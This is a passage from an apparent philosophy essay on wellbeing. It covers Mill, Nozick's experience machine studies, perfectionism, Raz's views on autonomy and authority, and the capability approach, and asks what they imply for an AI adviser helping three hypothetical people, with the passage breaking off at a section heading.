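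The most serious problem is with the judges. Suppose we want a panel to compare television with chamber music. To know chamber music well, the panellists must have spent years training their ears, and most of their friends probably play or go to concerts. They may find a quiz show dull partly because they have lost the ability to enjoy one. Their verdict shows what suits people with that training, but it is weaker evidence of what would suit Ana, who hasn't had it. Developers face the same problem when they choose experts to judge an AI's answers.

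Mill said that people who know the higher pleasures but end up choosing the lower have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones through lack of time or opportunity. That surely happens, but he did not consider that people can also lose their taste for the lower ones. And if his panel dismisses everyone who prefers television to music on the ground that they must have lost their taste for music, it can reach only one verdict. Plato's Socrates set up a similar panel in the *Republic*, on which only the philosopher was qualified to compare the pleasures of philosophy with those of money and honour, and he calculated that a philosopher king lives 729 times as pleasantly as a tyrant.

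Even a fair panel might not rule against Ana. Mill counts pleasures of the feelings and moral sentiments among the higher pleasures, along with those of the intellect, so an evening with friends probably qualifies. His test is whether people would give up one pleasure altogether for any amount of another, and Ana doesn't face that choice. She has some demanding work and some television, and she doesn't want to change the proportions. If most people who exchanged quiet evenings for a manager's job were glad they did, an assistant could usefully tell her so and let her weigh it herself.

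Mill's remarks about lost tastes fit the other two cases better. He says people take to inferior pleasures because they have access to no others, which could describe Bea, or because they can no longer enjoy any others, which could describe Carl. Both reasons raise doubts about how a person came to a pleasure, and those doubts would apply even to a refined pleasure such as chamber music.

### The experience machine

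Mill still thought that only pleasure matters. Nozick used his experience machine to challenge that view and the idea that a life is good if it feels good to the person living it. Someone inside the machine believes they are writing a great poem or bringing about world peace, and they are perfectly content. Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. We want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob". Finally, the machine would cut us off from any reality deeper than what people can construct.

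The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes this as an argument to the best explanation. Most people would refuse a life of bliss on the machine, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself. So the argument fails if something else explains the refusals better.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard thought something else did, and in a 2010 paper he reversed the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses arrives one Saturday morning, says your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. People should say yes if they care about reality, and no if they mostly want to keep the life they have.

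Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year students of philosophy and marketing one of seven versions of the experience machine story, including Nozick's own. In another version, students judged what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life on a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Students choosing for Boris had no life of their own at stake, and neither option would simply continue his life as it had been.

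| Study | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's version, choosing for oneself | 16% (13 of 79) |
| De Brigard | Already on the machine, and real life would be worse | 88% (21 of 24) |
| De Brigard | Already on the machine, and real life would be quite different | 59% |
| Basil Smith | Much the same, with a mixed group from two countries | 71% |
| Weijers | Choosing for Boris, who has spent half his life on one | 55% |

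The second row is weak evidence for the claim it is often quoted to support, that hardly anyone cares about reality once they are used to the machine. The sample was tiny, and those students had an ordinary reason to stay, since life outside would be worse. The third and fourth rows are fairer tests. Even there, as Smith pointed out, unplugging means losing everyone you know, which gives people a reason to stay that isn't a bias.

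An earlier run of Weijers's experiment gives some idea of how much attachment to the status quo matters by itself. When Boris had no history with the machine, 48% of 93 students thought he should connect, compared with 60% of 124 when he had already spent half his life on one. That difference of 12 percentage points falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the whole gap between the first and last rows of the table is about 39 points. So attachment to the status quo explains part of people's reluctance, but other factors explain more of it.

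Many people who refuse Nozick's experience machine don't accept the story as told. Weijers judged that 34% of the students who refused had rejected one of its conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had said to ignore these. Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the laypeople, also failed to imagine the case as described. The wording matters too. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But a pill that changes only how you feel leaves you in touch with the world, so it may be a different question.

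Weijers concluded that his least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the refusals to psychological factors, now including risk aversion.

Some philosophers have replied with new versions. One that Crisp proposed in 2006 compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one on a machine. More than 90% of the people in a 2017 study by Richard Rowland said that a stranger should choose the real one. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. And since choosing the real life meant giving nothing up, anyone who thought there was even a small chance that reality mattered would choose it.

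Another version is more relevant to decisions for a whole society. In 2021 K. Inglis described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant, heroin-like pleasure and nothing else. Only 5.3% of participants at a Chinese university called this a good future that we should want. Some may have been reacting to the thought of heroin, or judging the world morally instead of asking how good life would be for those in it. Still, a planner that maximised only contentment would aim for a future that nearly all of them rejected.

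Even if Nozick is right, his argument concerns illusion, and Ana's evenings are real, as are her friends and their affection for her. The experiments raise a different worry. If people tend to prefer whatever they already have, her refusal of the promotion might be partly inertia. An assistant could ask her whether, if she were already the manager, she would give up the post to get her evenings back. If she says yes, inertia isn't the explanation. If she says she would keep whichever she had, her preference is weaker than it looked, but that isn't a reason to take the promotion.

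Kraut disagrees with Nozick about the machine, and thinks that a music lover who hears Bach on it loses nothing by being deceived about where the sound comes from. But he also offers a case that bears more directly on contentment, in which a three-year-old plugs in to taste chocolate cake without interruption. At five she comes out, as Nozick's original rules allow every two years, and has to choose again. She has never known anything better, so she keeps choosing cake. She is fully satisfied, but Kraut says that she still isn't living as well as she could. A lifetime of real cake with no ill effects would be just as narrow, so the illusion isn't what makes her life poor.

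This is a better argument than the one about the oyster, because the child could have had a human life and nearly everyone would want one for her. Kraut concludes that individuals in general are not the final judges of what is good for them. The case supports the narrower claim that a child who has tried only cake is a poor judge of cake, and the obvious remedy is to let her try other things. It doesn't follow that we should overrule an adult who has tried other things and gone back to cake.

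### Ranking lives by achievement

Some perfectionists rank lives by what people achieve, regardless of how it feels. Friedrich Nietzsche is the usual example of the extreme version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "superman" version. It gives absolute weight to the excellence of a few great men, such as Socrates or Goethe, and none to anyone else's. On this view, neither Ana's contentment nor her promotion would matter.

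Thomas Hurka's perfectionism is more generous in that everyone's development counts. In his 1993 book he identifies the good life with the development of human nature, and he holds that we should seek the greatest development of all human beings at all times. Reaching a decent level is therefore not enough. If Ana had extraordinary talents and used them only up to a modest threshold, she would fall short, however content she was. This is probably the most direct case against her in the literature.

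Perfectionism based on human nature needs an account of that nature that gives plausible results and also explains why the things on its list are good for us. Dale Dorsey, among others, doubts that there is one. And if the goal is to develop human nature wherever it occurs, it is hard to see why Ana's own development should matter specially to her. Perfectionists who start from a list of objective goods can avoid both problems. They can say that a successful life needs enough friendship, knowledge and experience of beauty, and that people may stop there. Ana might well have enough. On any version of perfectionism, an assistant can give only limited help, since people have to develop most of their capacities for themselves.

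Thomas Nagel is concerned with what a society should support. He wrote in 1991 that creating and preserving the best is "just as important as the widespread dissemination of what is merely good enough". He accepted that this means unequal results and more specialised education for the talented, and he thought no sound egalitarianism would let haute cuisine and exquisite houses disappear just because not everyone can have them. Someone could agree with all that and still think well of Ana, just as someone can want great restaurants to exist and think that people who eat at home live perfectly good lives.

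Problems arise when someone turns a preference for the best into a formula and maximises it. Suppose a planner can raise one person's level of achievement from 9 to 10 or another's from 99 to 100.

| Value of a life | Gain from 9 to 10 | Gain from 99 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 10 − 9 = 1 | 100 − 99 = 1 |
| *p*² | 100 − 81 = 19 | 10,000 − 9,801 = 199 |

The first formula gives the planner no reason to prefer either person. The second favors helping the high achiever, even if that took ten times the resources, because 199 divided by 10 is still more than 19. The planner would even let the first person fall from 10 to 0, a loss of 100 under the formula, if that were necessary to raise the second from 99 to 100. The formula gives every life some value, so it is much milder than Nietzsche's view, but a planner following it could still sacrifice people who achieve little. The encyclopedia calls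 views of this kind "prioritarian", which is confusing because political philosophers normally use that word for giving priority to the worse off.

Squaring also fails to secure what Nagel wanted. Ten thousand people who each achieve 1 count for as much as one person who achieves 100, so enough mediocre achievements can still outweigh the best ones. Derek Parfit considered giving the best things in life absolute priority instead. But that brings back the problem with Mill's discontinuity, because even if a Picasso is better than a Braque, it is hardly infinitely better.

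### Perfectionism without the elitism

Perfectionists don't have to accept any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four ways of making the view more egalitarian. One is to use the first formula, so that a step from 9 to 10 counts the same as a step from 99 to 100. That removes the bonus for being ahead, but the planner will still favour talented people if an hour of teaching takes them two steps and takes others only one. So perfectionists who choose this option must also claim that large inequalities don't produce the most development overall, an empirical claim that may or may not be true.

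Baruch Spinoza thought that the most important goods, such as understanding, are not competitive, so one person's gain takes nothing from others and may help them. This is less true of goods in limited supply, such as places at a conservatoire, than of a theorem that has already been proved. The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green held that inequality stunts the rich as well as the poor, and that people can develop fully only in a society of rough equals. The last option is to accept that perfectionism tends towards inequality and limit it with a separate principle, such as everyone's right to an education whatever they are likely to achieve with it. This is the most dependable of the four options because it doesn't rest on any fact about talent or competition, although the equality then comes from the added principle rather than from perfectionism.

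The choice between these versions matters most for Bea, who has never had a chance to find out what she could do. A planner that adds up *p* would teach her if she gained as much from a year's schooling as anyone else. One that adds up *p*² would probably spend the money on a doctoral student, because Bea starts so far behind. Joseph Raz's perfectionism avoids the calculation because he denies that all worthwhile lives can be ranked on one scale.

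## Raz: promoting worthwhile lives without ranking them

Joseph Raz (1939–2022) taught legal and political philosophy at Oxford and later at Columbia. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that governments should help people live good lives and may act on sound judgements about which lives are good. He also thought that there are many good ways to live, that there is often no rational way to rank them, and that people should choose among them for themselves. So he rejected Rawls's neutrality, but he didn't want officials to decide whether Ana's evenings are better than her manager's.

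Philosophers usually call this position "perfectionist liberalism", a label Raz came to reject. Toscano Méndez (2022), in *Autonomía personal y pluralismo de valores en el liberalismo de Joseph Raz*, reports that thirty years after the book came out, Raz regretted having borrowed the word "perfectionism" from Rawls, because readers then classified him in Rawls's terms. He thought the label showed only that he disagreed with Rawls about how to justify political principles. It is also misleading because Raz, unlike Hurka, doesn't ask people to develop themselves as far as they can.

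### Success at something worth doing

Raz described wellbeing as the "whole-hearted and successful pursuit of valuable activities" over the course of a life. Most of these activities are part of long-term goals, such as having a good career or being a good parent. Floyd (2016), in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, explains that Raz sees such goals as the main influence on how well a life goes. Someone who drifts through a career his father picked falls short even if he does well in it, and so does someone who gives her life to a cause that turns out to be a fraud.

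The requirement that the activity be valuable separates Raz from desire theorists. Until about 1980 he thought that wanting something is itself a reason to pursue it, and Finnis (2025), in *Joseph Raz*, treats his change of mind as decisive for his whole philosophy of action. On his later view, people want things for reasons, and those reasons, rather than the desire, justify acting. Ana wants a quiet Friday because she enjoys her friends' company and needs the rest. If such an evening had nothing good about it, wanting it would not give her a reason to have it. Floyd's example is a man who longs to paint a shed because he dislikes the thought of the paint sitting unfulfilled in its tin. He would have a reason to paint it if the shed needed protection from the weather, but his longing doesn't give him one.

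Raz compared a successful gambler with a livestock farmer busy on his farm. Both may achieve their goals, but each pursues them because he believes they are worthwhile. If the gambler is wrong about that, his life is less successful than the farmer's. Raz therefore ranks some lives above others, though his example of the more successful life is ordinary farm work rather than composing symphonies.

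People mostly take their goals from practices they share with others. Nobody can practise medicine in a society that has none, or play chess alone. The value of a practice still isn't a matter of local opinion, since people outside the society that invented chess can recognise the ingenuity and concentration that make it worth playing. But because practices are shared, one person can't keep a way of life going without help, which is partly why Raz gives governments a role.

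Adopting a goal also gives people more reasons to pursue it, and those reasons grow stronger as they put more time and effort into it. If Ana has eaten with the same four friends every Friday for ten years, she has reasons to keep Fridays free that a newcomer to the town doesn't have. An adviser who compared the lives of managers and clerks in general would leave those reasons out.

Ana's life meets these standards. Friendship, bringing up children and doing a modest job properly are clearly valuable, and nothing in Raz's theory ranks them below art or science. Her television watching is less impressive, but someone who works all day has good reason to rest. As Gabriel notes, the aims Raz considers valid are quite varied, so an AI built to serve wellbeing in his sense would have to recognise a very large number of lives as good.

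### Being part author of one's life

Raz thought that in modern societies a good life must also be autonomous, meaning that the person is partly its author and shapes it through a series of choices. This requires the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) argues for conserving nature from the need for options, because environmental damage can take them away.

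Raz explained what "adequate" means with two stories. In the first, a man falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. He has enough food and, once he is used to the place, he doesn't suffer, but he can hardly move. He can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. In the second, a woman lives on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, so she has no chance to think about anything else.

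The Man in the Pit has only trivial choices. The Hounded Woman's choices are all momentous, because any wrong one may kill her, so she can't use them to decide what sort of life to lead. Raz concluded that people need both large and small choices, with real variety among them, so more options of the same kind would help neither the man nor the woman.

The Man in the Pit is an easy case because he is presumably miserable. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall considers someone who has hardly any options but happens to lead the life they would have chosen. Wall thinks this person still lacks something, because they have no control over whether they get what they want. If he is right, even sincere contentment isn't enough for autonomy.

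Raz denied that more choice is always better, or that people should have it in every part of life. He accepted that some people build much of their lives around things like parenthood, where choice is limited. He also tied the value of autonomy to modern conditions. He thought people in a society where they choose their own work, home and partner can prosper only if they can make such choices well, though people in other societies have lived good lives of other kinds.

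This makes his verdict on Bea depend on where she lives. Keeping house is worthwhile, and in a society where nobody chose an occupation, she might have had everything a good life there required. But if her brothers chose their trades while she could not, she has been denied choice in a society organized around it. Raz would say that others owe her better options, however content she is. Martha Nussbaum objects to basing politics on an ideal of autonomy that many religious citizens reject, and she starts from people's opportunities instead.

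Ana already exercised her autonomy when she considered a promotion and turned it down. She doesn't need to keep reconsidering it to remain the author of her life.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose Ana thinks hard about the promotion and can't find that either life would be better for her. This doesn't show that the two are exactly equal. If they were, any small improvement, such as a further £500 a year, would make the promotion the better choice, but most people in her position would not find that £500 settled the question.

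Raz called such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal in value. The mark of incommensurability is that one option can improve without becoming better than the other. For example, an extra £500 would make the promotion better than it was, but still not better than the evenings.

If Raz is right, no quantity measures how much better one of Ana's possible lives is than the other. Her ratings of 10 for the evenings and 6 for the promotion can still record how much she cares about each, but the multiplier from her first example has nothing to correct. The formulas that add up *p* or *p*² also fail, because they need one number for each life.

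The £500 test doesn't rule out a sceptic's reply that one of the lives is better and we just can't tell which. Someone who can't tell which of two heavy boxes weighs more will still be unsure after a coin is added to one, even though both have definite weights. Raz's better argument is about where value comes from. Toscano Méndez distinguishes a weak and a strong version of Raz's pluralism. On the weak version, there are several excellent ways of life, and nobody can have the virtues of all of them. A nun, for instance, can't also devote herself to raising a family. The strong version adds that these virtues can't be ranked. One explanation is that they answer to different basic concerns that don't reduce to one another, so a life of prayer and a life with children may have no common measure like the boxes' weight.

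How far incommensurability extends remains controversial. It clearly doesn't extend everywhere, since two identical jobs at different salaries are easy to compare. Where it holds, reason rules out some options and leaves several others that a person may sensibly take. In Raz's words, "reason does not determine what is to be done". People then choose by taste or by the goals they already have, and they aren't mistaken to do so.

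Floyd thinks incommensurability causes trouble for Raz's politics. Raz wanted governments to support a wide range of worthwhile options, including minority religions, cultures and arts, so that everybody has an adequate choice. He accepted that this would cost a lot and would often mean disproportionate support for small groups. But if art forms are incommensurable, a taxpayer who loves opera and has no interest in anything else the government might fund isn't being unreasonable when she votes for opera. If most people vote like that, the minority forms lose. Raz's replies rely on moral reasons having more force than personal goals. He needs them to succeed, because without a duty to provide options for other people, his pluralism could leave everyone free to choose only among whatever the majority happens to like.

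### Bad options and Carl's videos

Raz thought that autonomy improves a life only when a person uses it to pursue something good. A swindler's life is no better because he chose it freely. So a government has no reason to keep worthless options available for the sake of autonomy, provided people have enough good ones.

Other philosophers who value autonomy think this goes too far. In *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, David Enoch finds both Raz's claim that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and his claim that bad options don't matter for its value too strong. Wall argues that some people may need access to options that are in some respects immoral. He also points out that even excellent options do nothing for someone who finds none of them engaging.

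Raz didn't want governments to ban whatever they judged worthless. He restated Mill's harm principle so that the law may use coercion only to prevent harm, including harm that people do to themselves. He argued mainly that prison takes away good pursuits along with bad ones, so it is a poor way to protect anyone's autonomy. Robert George, in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991), replies that Raz's premises can't exclude laws against victimless immorality as a matter of principle. George seems right. Prison takes away almost everything a person might do, but a £20 fine doesn't, so Raz's argument depends on the size of the penalty. This is a weak point for anyone who hopes that perfectionism will leave contented people alone.

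**Carl** is the hard case. Watching short videos isn't plainly worthless, since some are funny and some teach carpentry. But he spends nearly all his free time on it, and watching whatever comes next is probably not a goal anyone could succeed at. Raz could say that Carl is pleased with his life but wrong about how well it is going.

We can also criticise Carl's evenings without judging the videos. Raz's definition of wellbeing requires whole-hearted pursuit, and a man who wishes late at night that he could stop isn't whole-hearted. Wall's idea of "enticing options" helps explain the problem. People tend to take up these options once they are available, even when they had decided beforehand not to. The extreme case is the song of the Sirens in the *Odyssey*, which sailors can't resist. Adding an enticing option gives a person more choice but can leave them less able to carry out their own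 plans.

Wall sees that this argument has a limit, because people also have an interest in discovering new things and changing their plans. Someone who takes up climbing and drops an evening course may have found a better life, and a friend who reminded her every night of her original plan would be a nuisance. So it proves little that Carl doesn't spend his evenings as he once intended. His repeated wish to stop and what he says about it the next afternoon are better evidence.

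Raz, unlike Rawls, would let a government tax short videos on the grounds that they waste people's time, if they really do. But the tax would also fall on a nurse who watches for twenty minutes after a night shift and is glad she did.

### Whether a wiser adviser would have authority

If some judgements about how to live are correct, a very capable AI might be better at making them than most people are, and it may seem that people should therefore do as it tells them. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", seems at first to support obeying the AI.

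On this view, an authority exists to serve the people it directs. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions, which apply here as follows:

- Ana would act better on the reasons she already has by trying to follow the directives than by deciding without them. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
- On the matter in question, it is more important that she acts on the best reasons than that she decides for herself.
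- The authority bases its directives on the reasons that already apply to her, and not on aims of its own.

When an authority meets these conditions, its directive replaces some of Ana's own reasons. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's point that a directive isn't just one more reason to add to the rest. To see why, suppose Ana fills in 70% of the difficult boxes on her tax return correctly and a tax program gets 95% right. She gets 95% if she always follows the program, but only 70% if she overrules it whenever she disagrees, because then she is always acting on her own judgement. So she gains from the program only if she follows it even when she thinks it is wrong.

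The discussion so far concerns what Raz called practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. A theoretical authority, such as a good weather forecaster, gives them reasons to believe something. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, draws this distinction before applying Raz's test to AI in government decisions, and *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) draws it in discussing Raz and generative AI. An AI could be the best available source on how managers feel five years after a promotion. Ana would then have good reason to believe its figures, but they wouldn't settle whether she should accept the post.

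If the two lives are incommensurable, it can't have practical authority over that choice, because it fails the first condition. Reason permits both lives, so nobody, however wise, can help her follow reason better by picking one. The dispute with the sceptic matters here because if one life is better and people merely can't tell which, a wiser judge might be able to, and the first condition would no longer rule out authority over her choice.

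The second condition would then have to protect her. It does little on matters such as tax returns or antibiotic doses, which hardly anyone cares about deciding for themselves. But even if a machine predicted perfectly which couples would be happy, many people would want to have chosen each other, and a marriage they entered on instructions would lack that. Choosing a career seems closer to choosing a spouse than to filing taxes, because it is part of how people make themselves who they are.

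Raz gave no formula for the cases in between, but he treated autonomy as one part of a good life, not as an absolute right, so the exception presumably no longer applies when the stakes are high enough. If an AI knew that Ana's fiancé had beaten two earlier partners and warned her, the value of deciding for herself would be a poor reason to disregard the warning. Philosophers who see autonomy as a kind of sovereignty, as Joel Feinberg did, would still say that the decision belongs to her, while Raz can say only that it usually does. His protection for personal decisions also weakens as advisers improve, so it may not reassure people who expect them to improve a great deal.

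The exception also looks different when someone delegates many small decisions rather than one. Ana might reasonably let an AI choose her phone contract, her holiday, her exercise routine and which invitations to accept. Making any one of these choices herself wouldn't make her the author of her life, but making all of them might. Wall holds that autonomy is a continuing pattern of living, so a person can't secure it with one free choice to hand over all later ones. On that view, the second condition has to apply to all the decisions someone delegates, taken together, as well as to each one.

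Delegation can also support autonomy. Raz thought people could use their autonomy wisely by leaving certain matters to someone better placed to judge them. Carl might set a program to stop his videos at eleven. He would then more often do what he has reason to do. He doesn't value deciding each night when to stop, and he can see for himself whether the arrangement works.

That last point raises a difficulty in Raz's theory. In his later work he wrote that an authority must be "knowable to its subjects", since people can't reliably follow one they can't identify. Ana can check whether a tax program is accurate, but she can't easily find out whether an AI is right about how to live, because she will never see how the other life would have gone. Under Raz's requirement, even a wiser AI would have no authority over her until she had good reason to believe it was wiser.

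Kirby argues that Raz's writings don't consistently support the requirement that people be able to see that an authority is legitimate, and that Raz has to choose whether to keep it. With the requirement, following an authority is compatible with relying on one's own judgement, but a government with true beliefs about the good lacks authority over citizens whose false beliefs stop them from accepting that it knows better. Dropping the requirement restores the government's authority but gives up the claim that its subjects remain self-reliant. For an AI adviser, the requirement seems worth keeping, because without it an AI could have a right to direct people who can't tell it apart from a confident fraud.

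Some critics reject the whole approach. Stephen Darwall, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), argues that the benefit of obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority. Ana's sister may be an excellent judge of what suits Ana, and Ana may do well to follow her advice exactly, but it doesn't follow that Ana wrongs her sister by ignoring it. Himma also rejects the normal justification thesis, arguing that being cleverer than someone doesn't give you a right to tell them what to do. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, finds that Raz's reply to an earlier counterexample from Darwall seems to rely on two principles about knowledge, so Raz's defence again depends on what the person being directed can know. Writing about AI and power, Lazar (2024) adds in *Automatic Authorities* that good purposes aren't enough to justify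 power unless the right people hold it.

A wise AI can only give advice if Darwall is right, but if Raz is right it could also have authority over some matters, though probably not over whether Ana takes the promotion.

### Steering people without forcing them

Raz mostly wanted governments to act without issuing commands. They can pay for a museum, teach music in schools or make gambling more expensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several objections to such measures, and each is also relevant to an adviser who nudges people.

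Jeremy Waldron argued in 1989 that deliberately changing what people's options cost them can be manipulation. Suppose a theatre seat costs £40 to provide and a cinema seat £10, and a government subsidises the theatre so that both sell for £10. Someone who now goes to the play may be responding to the lower price rather than to the merits of plays over films. Waldron added that doing this on purpose treats people as unable to judge the options on their merits.

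George Sher replied that every government shapes preferences and incentives in ways that bypass people's reasoning, even if it has no views about the good life. A new motorway, for example, brings a shopping centre within reach and ruins a country walk. Sher concluded that a government doesn't reduce autonomy any further by producing such effects intentionally. Some measures might even increase it if they offset pressures that were already distorting people's choices, as limits on betting advertisements could.

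Sher's reply deals with the effects on choice, but not fully with the complaint about intention. People often resent being steered deliberately more than they resent an accident with the same result. Ana can see a subsidy that a parliament debates and publishes, and she can argue against it. That makes the subsidy easier to defend on this point than the articles about regretted careers that an assistant might slip into her reading.

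Quong complains that steering insults people. Besides replying that anyone can make mistakes, perfectionists can distinguish two kinds of policy. One helps people make decisions that are really theirs, for instance by teaching them to compare loans. The other encourages them to choose particular pursuits because those are more valuable, and only this kind may seem insulting. Raz has a further reply for many of his own policies. A choir needs singers, a hall and someone to train the next generation, and no individual can supply all that, however competent. A government can therefore pay for the hall without thinking anybody is bad at choosing. This reply doesn't cover a campaign to persuade people like Ana to be more ambitious.

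Ronald Dworkin based the objection on a right to ethical independence. He accepted that people can't escape the influence of others' ideas about how to live, but insisted that their ethical environment should grow "organically by the decisions of millions of people" and that political majorities shouldn't impose it. Perfectionists answer that he exaggerates the right people have to make the important decisions about their own lives, which doesn't require governments never to promote anything good. For example, a woman can be free to choose her work, religion and partner in a city that subsidises its orchestra.

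Dworkin's picture also fits some environments badly. The app's designers strongly influence how Carl spends his evenings, and the decisions of a handful of designers are no more the free decisions of millions than a parliament's are. If the government stayed out to protect Carl's independence, the designers' influence would remain. That is a reason to limit what they may do to hold his attention, but it doesn't show that the government should choose his pastimes.

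Will Kymlicka raised a different doubt about whether steering can work at all. He held that other people can't improve someone's life by running it on values which that person doesn't accept, a claim called the endorsement constraint. It is very plausible for religion, since someone forced by the police to attend church gets little from the service. If it holds generally, pushing Ana into the promotion would not improve her life while she saw no point in it, even if managing were the more valuable activity.

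Critics reply that religious worship is a special case. People with no opinion about art might visit a museum because they get a tax break for going. They don't endorse art beforehand, but they aren't alienated from it either, and some of them may get something out of the visit. Thomas Hurka adds that the constraint has less force against discouraging a worthless activity than against compelling a good one, because people can still choose for themselves among everything else. Dworkin tried to extend the constraint to cover discouragement too. He saw a good life as a skilled response to a challenge, and thought that others spoil the challenge if they remove the bad options in advance. Richard Arneson and others have criticised this view. It does seem odd that Carl's life would be better for containing an app that is hard to put down.

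Raz already accepts part of Kymlicka's view, because he requires people to pursue their goals whole-heartedly. This requirement protects Ana from being pushed into a career she dislikes, but it doesn't settle whether steady pressure would be acceptable if it brought her to like that career. She would then endorse her new life, but her endorsement would be a poor justification for the steering that produced it. In that case, the objection about manipulation matters more than the one about endorsement.

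### Neutrality among good lives

Raz's pluralism itself gives people who accept it a reason to limit what governments promote. In 2010, Wall proposed a restricted principle of neutrality. It applies when two or more ideals of the good are open to people in a society, each has followers there, and reason can't rank them as better or worse than one another. In that case, the state should support them neutrally, so far as it promotes the good.

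Wall's principle would stop a government from favouring ambitious careers over quiet ones if both are worthwhile and neither is better, but it would allow a government to favour both over a life of gambling. The principle allows for Raz's view that some conceptions of the good are "worthless and demeaning" and that politics should curtail them.

Wall's principle therefore gives Ana much the same protection as Rawls's, but only if the people applying it judge that her life is among the good ones and that there is no better argument for ranking ambition above it. Rawls's version was meant to work without those judgements. An official who was sure that achievement matters most could accept Wall's principle and still campaign against quiet evenings, because he thinks reason can rank the two.

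The requirement that an ideal already have followers also leaves out some ways of life. If nobody in Bea's town has ever seen a woman run a business, that way of life may have no followers there for a neutral government to support. Raz's duty to provide an adequate range of options goes further, because meeting it depends on what Bea could do with her life as well as on which ways of life her neighbours already follow.

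## Sen and Nussbaum: securing real opportunities

Anyone who wants to widen Bea's options first has to find out which ones she already has. Her contentment doesn't settle that, and neither does an inventory of what she owns. In 1979 the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed looking at what people are actually able to do and be, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on the idea. Philosophers call it the capability approach. (AI researchers use "capabilities" for what a model can do, which is a different thing.)

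### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well fed or having friends. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the difference with Sen's example of fasting. Someone who fasts and someone who is starving may eat equally little, so their functioning is the same with respect to food. But the person who fasts could eat, and Sen described fasting as "choosing to starve when one does have other options".

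A real opportunity takes more than permission. A woman may have the legal right to vote but be unable to because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no car. Sen uses the term "conversion factors" for whatever determines how much a person can get out of a resource. A bicycle gives its owner little mobility if she never learned to ride (a personal factor), if her neighbours don't tolerate women on bicycles (a social factor) or if there are no decent roads (an environmental factor).

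Sen criticizes other ways of measuring how people are doing for neglecting conversion factors. Rawls's index of primary goods gives two people with the same income the same score, even if one of them has to spend much of hers on a wheelchair. A utilitarian would look at satisfaction instead, and may send extra money to the person who can walk if the wheelchair user is easily pleased and the other person is not.

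London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, restate Sen's notation for AI developers. Let *x* be the resources a person uses, *c* her own characteristics and *s* the conditions of her society. A way of using the resources, *f*, turns all this into a bundle of functionings:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *c*, *s*)

Her capability set, *Q*, contains every bundle *b* she could reach through some choice of *x* and *f*. She can't change *c* or *s* when she chooses. She ends up with only one bundle, but under the capability approach, how good her situation is depends partly on what else was in *Q*.

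Suppose Ana and Bea both cook, see a friend and watch television one Tuesday. Their days are the same in *b* but differ in *Q*, because Ana could have been preparing for a manager's job and Bea could not.

*Q* contains whole bundles because people can't always combine the things they could do separately. A poorly paid single parent may be able to hold a job or look after her children properly, but not both. Ana's set contains a bundle with the promotion and another with free evenings, but none with both, so counting them as separate opportunities would exaggerate her freedom.

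### Sen's open question and Nussbaum's list

A larger capability set isn't always better. A second brand of washing liquid adds bundles to *Q* but improves hardly anyone's life. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) makes the same point about technology, that not every expansion of capabilities leads to more flourishing. So someone has to decide which capabilities matter and how much.

Sen thinks that communities should decide this through public discussion, and he refuses to defend "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities". He does say that the capabilities that count are those people "have reason to value". This lets him deny that contentment is the last word, since a destitute person may rate her life highly and a smoker may value cigarettes. But the phrase is ambiguous, and Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko have found three readings of it in the literature:

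- Ana has reason to value her evenings if she has thought about them and concluded that they are valuable.
- She has reason to value whatever she *would* value after proper reflection or public debate.
- She has reason to value them if they are objectively valuable, whatever she thinks.

The first reading protects Ana. The last is perfectionism, and an official who accepted it could discount her preference while claiming to follow Sen.

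*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) points out that leaving the choice of capabilities to public discussion also has a practical problem, because the discussion may not produce an agreed set. One suggested shortcut is to weight each capability by how much it contributes to people's satisfaction with life. That would make contentment the standard again, and opportunities that nobody misses would count for little.

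Nussbaum names ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes forming a conception of the good and planning one's life; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a life lacking even one of them falls short of human dignity. She holds that every government owes every citizen a threshold level of each, and she wants constitutions to guarantee it. Because the ten differ in kind, more of one can't make up for too little of another, so a country with excellent hospitals still fails its girls if it has no schools for them.

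Nussbaum doesn't specify what justice requires above the thresholds. She presents the list as a political conception in Rawls's sense, meaning it covers what governments owe people and leaves open what makes a life good. She hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can reach an overlapping consensus on it.

### Nussbaum's case against Raz

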